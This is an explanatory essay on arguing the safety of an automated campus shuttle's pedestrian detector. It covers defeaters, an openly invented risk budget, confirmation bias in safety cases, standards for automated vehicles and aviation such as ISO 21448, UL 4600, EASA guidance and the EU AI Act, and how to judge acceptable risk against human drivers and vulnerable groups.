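| From photographs to pedestrians | Each robustness proof covers tiny changes to one picture, and nobody has a formula for "pedestrian" |
| From the verified network to the one in the vehicle | Rounding, libraries or software versions may differ |
| From the test to all future use | The test shows only that the detector misses fewer than about 1 pedestrian in 330 in similar conditions |
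| From "no failures so far" to "safe" | The sentence gives no acceptable failure rate and does not say whose risk it limits |

Each row is an undercutting defeater, so the system could be safe even though the evidence doesn't show it. The developers could truthfully print that, if the brakes perform as stated, the controller stops the shuttle for any pedestrian who is standing in its path and appears on the object list while the shuttle is still more than 12 metres away. This claim is less impressive, but a passenger who read it would know to ask about the object list.

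### A claim with its limits stated

Suppose the developers now improve the detector and set the braking threshold at 13.2 metres, to allow for distance errors of up to 10 per cent. They then run a longer test, keep an attendant on board and rewrite the claim:

| What the claim must state | The shuttle's claim |
|---|---|
| Function | Stop before reaching a pedestrian who is standing in the path while more than 12 metres remain |
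| Operational design domain | The campus route at up to 8 metres per second, in daylight, without snow, and not on event days such as the carnival |
| Property | When 12 metres remain, the pedestrian is on the object list with a distance accurate to 10 per cent, and the shuttle then stops in time |
| Form of guarantee | Probabilistic: at most 1 failure in 5,000 encounters, with 95 per cent confidence in the measured part |
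| Assumptions | Encounters are independent and resemble those in the test; the three assumed figures in the budget below are high enough |
| Version | Detector 4.2 and controller 1.7, on the computer, camera and libraries used in the test |
| Residual risk | Up to one failure every 100 days at 50 encounters a day, plus people who step out less than 12 metres ahead |
| Grounds for withdrawal | One missed pedestrian, any change to the version, or a lasting change in who uses the route |

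The figure of 1 in 5,000 comes from a risk budget, which divides the permitted failures among their possible causes. All the figures in this budget are invented.

| Cause of failure | Basis | Failures per million encounters |
|---|---|---|
| The braking rule is wrong although its assumptions hold | Proved | 0 |
| The pedestrian is missing from the list or has the wrong distance | Estimated: 36,900 encounters without such a failure | 100 |
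| The brakes are slower or weaker than stated | Estimated: 184,400 brake tests without such a failure | 20 |
| The computer does not run the controller as the proof assumes | Assumed | 10 |
| The shuttle is in service outside its design domain, for example after snow begins | Assumed | 30 |
| Encounters have become harder since the test | Assumed | 40 |
| Total | | 200 |

The total of 200 per million is 1 in 5,000. Adding the probabilities gives a valid upper limit even if the causes are related.

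The tests needed more trials than the rule n ≈ 3 / p gives because the budget contains two measured figures. If each had 95 per cent confidence, the developers could claim only 90 per cent confidence that both were right. They therefore used 97.5 per cent for each, which requires about 3.7 / p trials. At 50 encounters a day, the detector test takes two years.

No test supports the assumed rows, which account for 80 of the 200 failures. The developers could defend these rows with reasons, such as a rule that the attendant checks the weather every hour, but readers should know that two-fifths of the budget rests on judgement. A possible defeater for the brake tests is that the developers ran them on a dry test rig, in which case the results do not show how the shuttle brakes on wet leaves.

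The budget lets us state in advance what would refute the claim. If the detector misses its first pedestrian after 40,000 encounters, including those in the test, the upper limit on its failure rate at 97.5 per cent confidence rises to about 5.6 / 40,000, or 140 per million. The total is then 240 per million, which exceeds the claimed 1 in 5,000 (200 per million), so the claim no longer holds.

To notice this, the operator has to keep looking for missed pedestrians after the test ends. Hawkins and colleagues also require developers to monitor their main assumptions during operation. In one of their examples, a car measures the light level and hands control back to a human driver when it is too dark for its pedestrian detector. They also require developers to repeat the deployment stage for every update.

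### Confirmation bias

People who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. Nancy Leveson raised this objection to safety cases in 2011, and thought engineers should instead try to show how a system could be unsafe. An example is the British Nimrod patrol aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the work largely as paperwork.

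Bloomfield and Rushby accept that confirmation bias is a natural concern. They note that good external reviewers help but usually arrive near the end of a project. Assurance 2.0 makes the search for defeaters part of writing the case, and requires the case's authors to record how they dealt with each one. It also suggests a countercase, in which a separate team argues that the system is unsafe. This is easier than arguing that the system is safe, because a single strong defeater is enough.

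The record of defeaters also needs checking, because a team could appear thorough by listing a dozen trivial doubts and dismissing them all. *Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends recording the reason for dismissing each defeater, and warns about numbers that only look rigorous and defeaters that merely inflate confidence. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) classifies defeaters from published safety cases for reviewers, though its value to users is still untested.

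These replies are sensible, but there is little evidence so far that they work. Bloomfield and Rushby wrote in 2020 that the usefulness of countercases would have to be evaluated in practice. Alternatives such as checklists are also open to bias, since an engineer can tick a box too readily. A written argument at least lets an outsider find the weak step. The protection is stronger if the developers commit to grounds for withdrawal before the shuttle enters service, because they will then find it harder to explain away a missed pedestrian.

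### Standards and laws

Most standards for automated vehicles require some kind of safety argument but leave much of its content to developers. ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, sorts scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Developers have to reduce the known hazardous scenarios, such as low sun behind a pedestrian, and look for unknown ones. The student behind the cardboard is an unknown hazardous scenario until someone discovers the problem. The standard requires an acceptance criterion but does not set a single failure rate for all vehicles.

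ISO/PAS 8800 extends this approach to AI components in road vehicles. It covers their whole life, including how training data is selected and how the component is monitored in use, and calls for an assurance argument. UL 4600, an American standard for vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision, has the broadest requirements for a safety case. It lists many topics that the case must consider, requires an independent assessment, and has developers define measurements for detecting during operation that a claim has become false. These measurements correspond to the grounds for withdrawal in the shuttle's claim. UL 4600 does not prescribe an acceptable level of risk either.

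Aviation is developing separate rules. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) expects evidence that an AI system performs its function safely and reliably within a declared operational domain. For machine learning, this includes controls on how developers collect, select and label data, because a model's behaviour depends on its training. EASA also suggests that authorities ask what the system should not be used for. The answer would be a useful addition to any claim of trustworthiness.

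EASA published a proposal for detailed specifications in November 2025. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the comment period closed in March 2026 and that the agency had not yet published its responses in September. It also reports that a second proposal will follow, with rules for particular fields of aviation.

The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a joint standard on how to develop and certify aircraft systems that use machine learning. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September 2025. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a planned publication date of June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* now gives a target of 31 December 2026.

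| Document | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Published in 2022 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published in December 2024 as a publicly available specification, a form that ISO uses ahead of a full standard |
| UL 4600 | Third edition published in 2023 |
| EASA guidance | Issue 2 of its concept paper published in March 2024, proposed Issue 3 in June 2026 |
| EASA specifications | Proposed, not adopted |
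| SAE ARP6983 / EUROCAE ED-324 | Draft |
| EU AI Act | In force since August 2024, with its duties for high-risk systems postponed |

The EU AI Act sets requirements for high-risk systems in areas such as risk management, data quality, accuracy and human oversight. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that a July 2026 amendment moved the start of these duties to December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

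The postponement matters less for vehicles and aircraft because most of these duties do not apply to them directly. Instead, the Act requires EU lawmakers to take its requirements into account when they write rules for these sectors. EASA's November 2025 proposal is one result. If the shuttle needs approval as a road vehicle, its developers should therefore look mainly to the vehicle approval rules.

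### What level of risk is acceptable?

AMLAS takes the acceptable level of risk as an input. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that this level can be based on a comparison with an existing system, on standards, or on the views of experts and users. For automated driving, the obvious comparison is with human drivers, and one proposal is to accept any vehicle that is safer than they are on average.

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND made the main argument for this bar in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). They compared many possible futures and found that introducing automated cars when they are slightly safer than human drivers would usually save more lives than waiting until they are nearly perfect. People die in ordinary crashes during the delay, and the cars may improve faster once they are in use.

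Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon engineer and UL 4600's principal author, considers better average safety necessary but not sufficient. He and the legal scholar William Widen argue that a vehicle must also avoid shifting risk onto vulnerable people and driving in ways that would be negligent in a human. Car safety standards define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, and a risk can be unreasonable for one group even when the total risk is low.

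A system can meet one of the two bars and miss the other. Suppose a human driver fails to stop for 1 in 10,000 pedestrians, whoever the pedestrian is. An automated shuttle fails to stop for 1 in 50,000 people on foot but 1 in 500 wheelchair users, who account for 1 in 200 encounters.

| | Encounters | Human failures | Shuttle failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| People on foot | 995,000 | 99.5 | 19.9 |
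| Wheelchair users | 5,000 | 0.5 | 10 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 100 | 29.9 |

The shuttle reduces failures by 70 per cent but makes the route 20 times more dangerous for wheelchair users. Someone who judges it by the average failure rate could reply that human drivers also put some people at greater risk, such as those wearing dark clothing at night, and that keeping the human driver would cause about 70 additional failures. Koopman's side could answer that the wheelchair users gain nothing from the change and never agreed to it. The developers could often avoid the choice by first correcting the weakness with wheelchairs, if they knew about it.

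Proving that every group meets the standard is much harder than proving that the average does. Only 1 encounter in 200 involves a wheelchair user, so showing from normal operation that the detector misses at most 1 in 10,000 wheelchair users would take 6 million encounters, or 329 years. Staged encounters with volunteers would be faster, but they can only cover groups that the developers have thought of.

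A reasonable compromise would be to require a better average, set separate limits for groups known to be vulnerable, and treat repeated failures with any other group as grounds for withdrawal. The human benchmark could also be stricter. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 compares automated vehicles with careful and competent drivers instead of average ones.

The shuttle's revised claim would probably fail any of these tests if the attendant left. The EU's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles mention an indicative limit of one death in 10 million hours of operation. With 50 encounters in an eight-hour day, a failure rate of 1 in 5,000 means one failure every 800 hours. Even if only 1 failure in 100 were fatal, there would be one death every 80,000 hours, 125 times the indicative limit.
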